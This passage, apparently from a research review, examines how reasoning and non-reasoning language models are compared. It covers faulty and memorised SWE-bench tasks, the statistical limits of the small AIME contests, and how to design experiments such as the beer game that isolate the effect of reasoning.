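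V3 and V3-Base are even easier to confuse. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a detailed study of R1's reasoning, names V3-Base in a section heading but gives "DeepSeek-V3" as the starting point of R1's training in that section's first sentence. Anyone who takes the sentence literally will think R1 is V3 with reasoning added.

OpenAI has also used the label "reasoning model" loosely. For a study of whether models had memorised SWE-bench, it selected GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash "to exclude reasoning models". But Tewolde and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning both on and off in their public goods games. OpenAI presumably meant that it used the models with reasoning switched off.

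### SWE-bench: wrong grades and remembered answers

Faulty tests add to these errors. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, usually tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for things the task had not asked for.

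One task is to make a diagram tool recognise a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test, are faulty. If nobody could solve them honestly, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now marks the test as "flawed", cites an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

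Models can also pass a faulty task by remembering the answer. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software, which helped it guess what the hidden tests required.

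Benchmarks can also pass inadequate work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), reviewers found that a project would not accept many of the changes by GPT-5 and four Claude models that had passed the automatic tests.

Scores also depend on the program a model works through. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its program and testing environment and raised its token limits, and the models it retested did significantly better. Such differences may partly explain a gap between two developers' published scores.

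These faults probably matter less for R1 and V3 than for the GPT pair. R1 and V3 share a pretrained base, so anything memorized in pretraining should help both. Their gap of 7.2 points over 500 tasks is about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so it is probably real but small. GPT-5 leads GPT-4.1 by 20 points, and outsiders can't tell how much of this lead comes from training on more of the answers.

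### AIME: only thirty problems

The year's two AIME papers have 15 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a true success rate $p$ on problems of this kind, the standard error of its score on $n$ problems is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80% on 30 problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 30}$, or about 7.3 percentage points. Another set of 30 equally difficult problems could easily produce a score of 73% or 87%.

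DeepSeek averaged V3's AIME score over 16 runs, which makes the model's own randomness matter less but does nothing about the small number of problems. With $k$ runs, and $p_i$ as the chance of solving problem $i$,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a model always solves 20 of the 30 problems and solves each of the others 40% of the time, for an average of 80%. Both $\text{Var}(p_i)$ and the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ are then 0.08. The standard error is 7.3 points for one run and 5.3 for the average of 16. More runs could not bring it below 5.2, because a different contest would have different problems.

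R1's 41-point lead over V3 on AIME 2024 is far too large to be chance, at about 3.5 standard errors if each model is run once. GPT-4.1's 9-point lead over V3 is less than one standard error, so AIME 2024 cannot reliably rank these two non-reasoning models.

The test is also too small to reveal much about memorised answers. GPT-4.1's knowledge ends in June 2024, after the 2024 contest and before the 2025 one. It scored 48.1% on the first and 46.4% on the second. These similar scores are only weak evidence that it had not memorised the 2024 answers, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points. GPT-4.1 could have memorised the answers to several problems without scoring clearly higher on the 2024 contest.

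GPQA Diamond has more questions, and its scores vary less. *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade* reports an independent evaluation in which GPT-4.1 scored 67%, with a margin of error of 3 points, close to the 66% OpenAI reported. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 66% and did better than the full model on two sets of competition mathematics problems, so ranking the two by mathematics scores would put the smaller model first.

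### A design that would isolate reasoning

Jiang and colleagues gave the deep and shallow roles to different models instead of telling one model to think harder. This avoids the risk that an agent merely acts out its instructions, but any other difference between the models could also affect the results. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model avoids both problems.

For example, four copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could play the beer game with reasoning off and then with it on. To test mixed teams, the experimenter would change the setting at only one of the four stages. Measuring the effect of reasoning training would instead require training two copies of the same pretrained base, one with reasoning training and one without.

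A reasoning agent writes more than an agent that orders immediately, so the experiment needs a third condition in which the agent has reasoning switched off but writes out its steps in the reply, at about the length the reasoning agent typically writes. If written steps and built-in reasoning produced the same costs, any gain over ordering immediately would come from writing out steps of any kind. If built-in reasoning still did better, the trained way of reasoning would have some value of its own. Researchers should also report how many tokens each agent wrote, because with equal token limits, one agent may use its whole limit and another only a tenth.

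All the agents should have the same memory. Each could receive the same record of past orders and deliveries, and the experimenter would show agents their earlier reasoning either in every condition or in none. Otherwise, a reasoning agent that can reread last week's plan has an advantage unrelated to how well it reasons this week.

Testing a model at several effort levels, rather than just two, would show whether more reasoning steadily improves its decisions, helps only up to a point, or makes them worse. In the 15-round public goods game, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased but earned less.

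Both conditions should also face the same sequences of customer demand, which a fixed random seed makes easy. Let $\sigma_D^2$ be the variance in a game's cost due to demand and $\sigma_M^2$ the variance due to the model's own randomness. If demand affects both conditions equally, the difference between two averages of $n$ games has a variance of

$$\frac{2(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_M^2)}{n} \;\text{ with separate demand,} \qquad \frac{2\sigma_M^2}{n} \;\text{ with shared demand}$$

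Using the same demand sequences across conditions does not remove the second part of the variance. If costs vary as much as GPT-5 mini's did, a study still needs the roughly 70 games per condition calculated earlier. If differences in demand added an equal amount of variance, a study with separate demand sequences would need about 140 games per condition.

Finally, a study should test the comparison it is about, which Jiang and colleagues did not do. Whether reasoning helps more when agents can see the whole chain also needs a direct test. Information sharing increased the saving from reasoning by about 100 in the GPT family and reduced it by 86 in the DeepSeek family. To find out whether either change is more than chance, one would have to test the difference between the savings with and without information sharing, counting each game as one observation.

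### The closest existing studies

Andric meets more of these conditions than the other studies of several agents. Andric switched reasoning on and off, varied the notes and the output limit, and gave each run its own seed. Andric also tested several effort levels, though only with Gemini. None of the 90 runs at these levels ended in agreement. The highest level produced so many badly formatted replies that Andric excluded it. Between the two levels that gave clean results, the variety of moves rose only from 0.02 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

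Andric's experiment could have detected an improvement from reasoning but not any harm, because agents almost never agreed even without it. None of the 135 runs with reasoning ended in agreement, so the true rate is unlikely to be above 3%, which limits how large an improvement is plausible. The agents also had no payoffs, so the results do not show whether reasoning improved their decisions. Andric's main significance tests compare reasoning with the notebook rather than with reasoning turned off.

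Hakimov and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in scored bargaining games, but the agents could write far more when reasoning was on.

Jiwatode and colleagues varied the settings more systematically, though with a single player. Four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, moved through mazes in which they sometimes had to find keys. The researchers tested every combination of model size, thinking on or off, plans of 1, 5 or 10 moves, and an explicit description of the game's causes and effects or none. They ran each combination twice on each of 15 levels, for a total of 720 games with thinking and 720 without.

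Thinking raised the share of games won by about 36 percentage points overall, and by 51, 28 and 27 points in the three mazes. Both modes used the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the gain. However, the researchers did not match output length between the modes, and they set the sampling temperature to 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. Planning several moves at a time reduced the average time per move, which would also be useful in a real-time game. The mazes had no other players and did not change while the model was thinking, so the experiment would have to be repeated with several agents before its result could be applied to the beer game.
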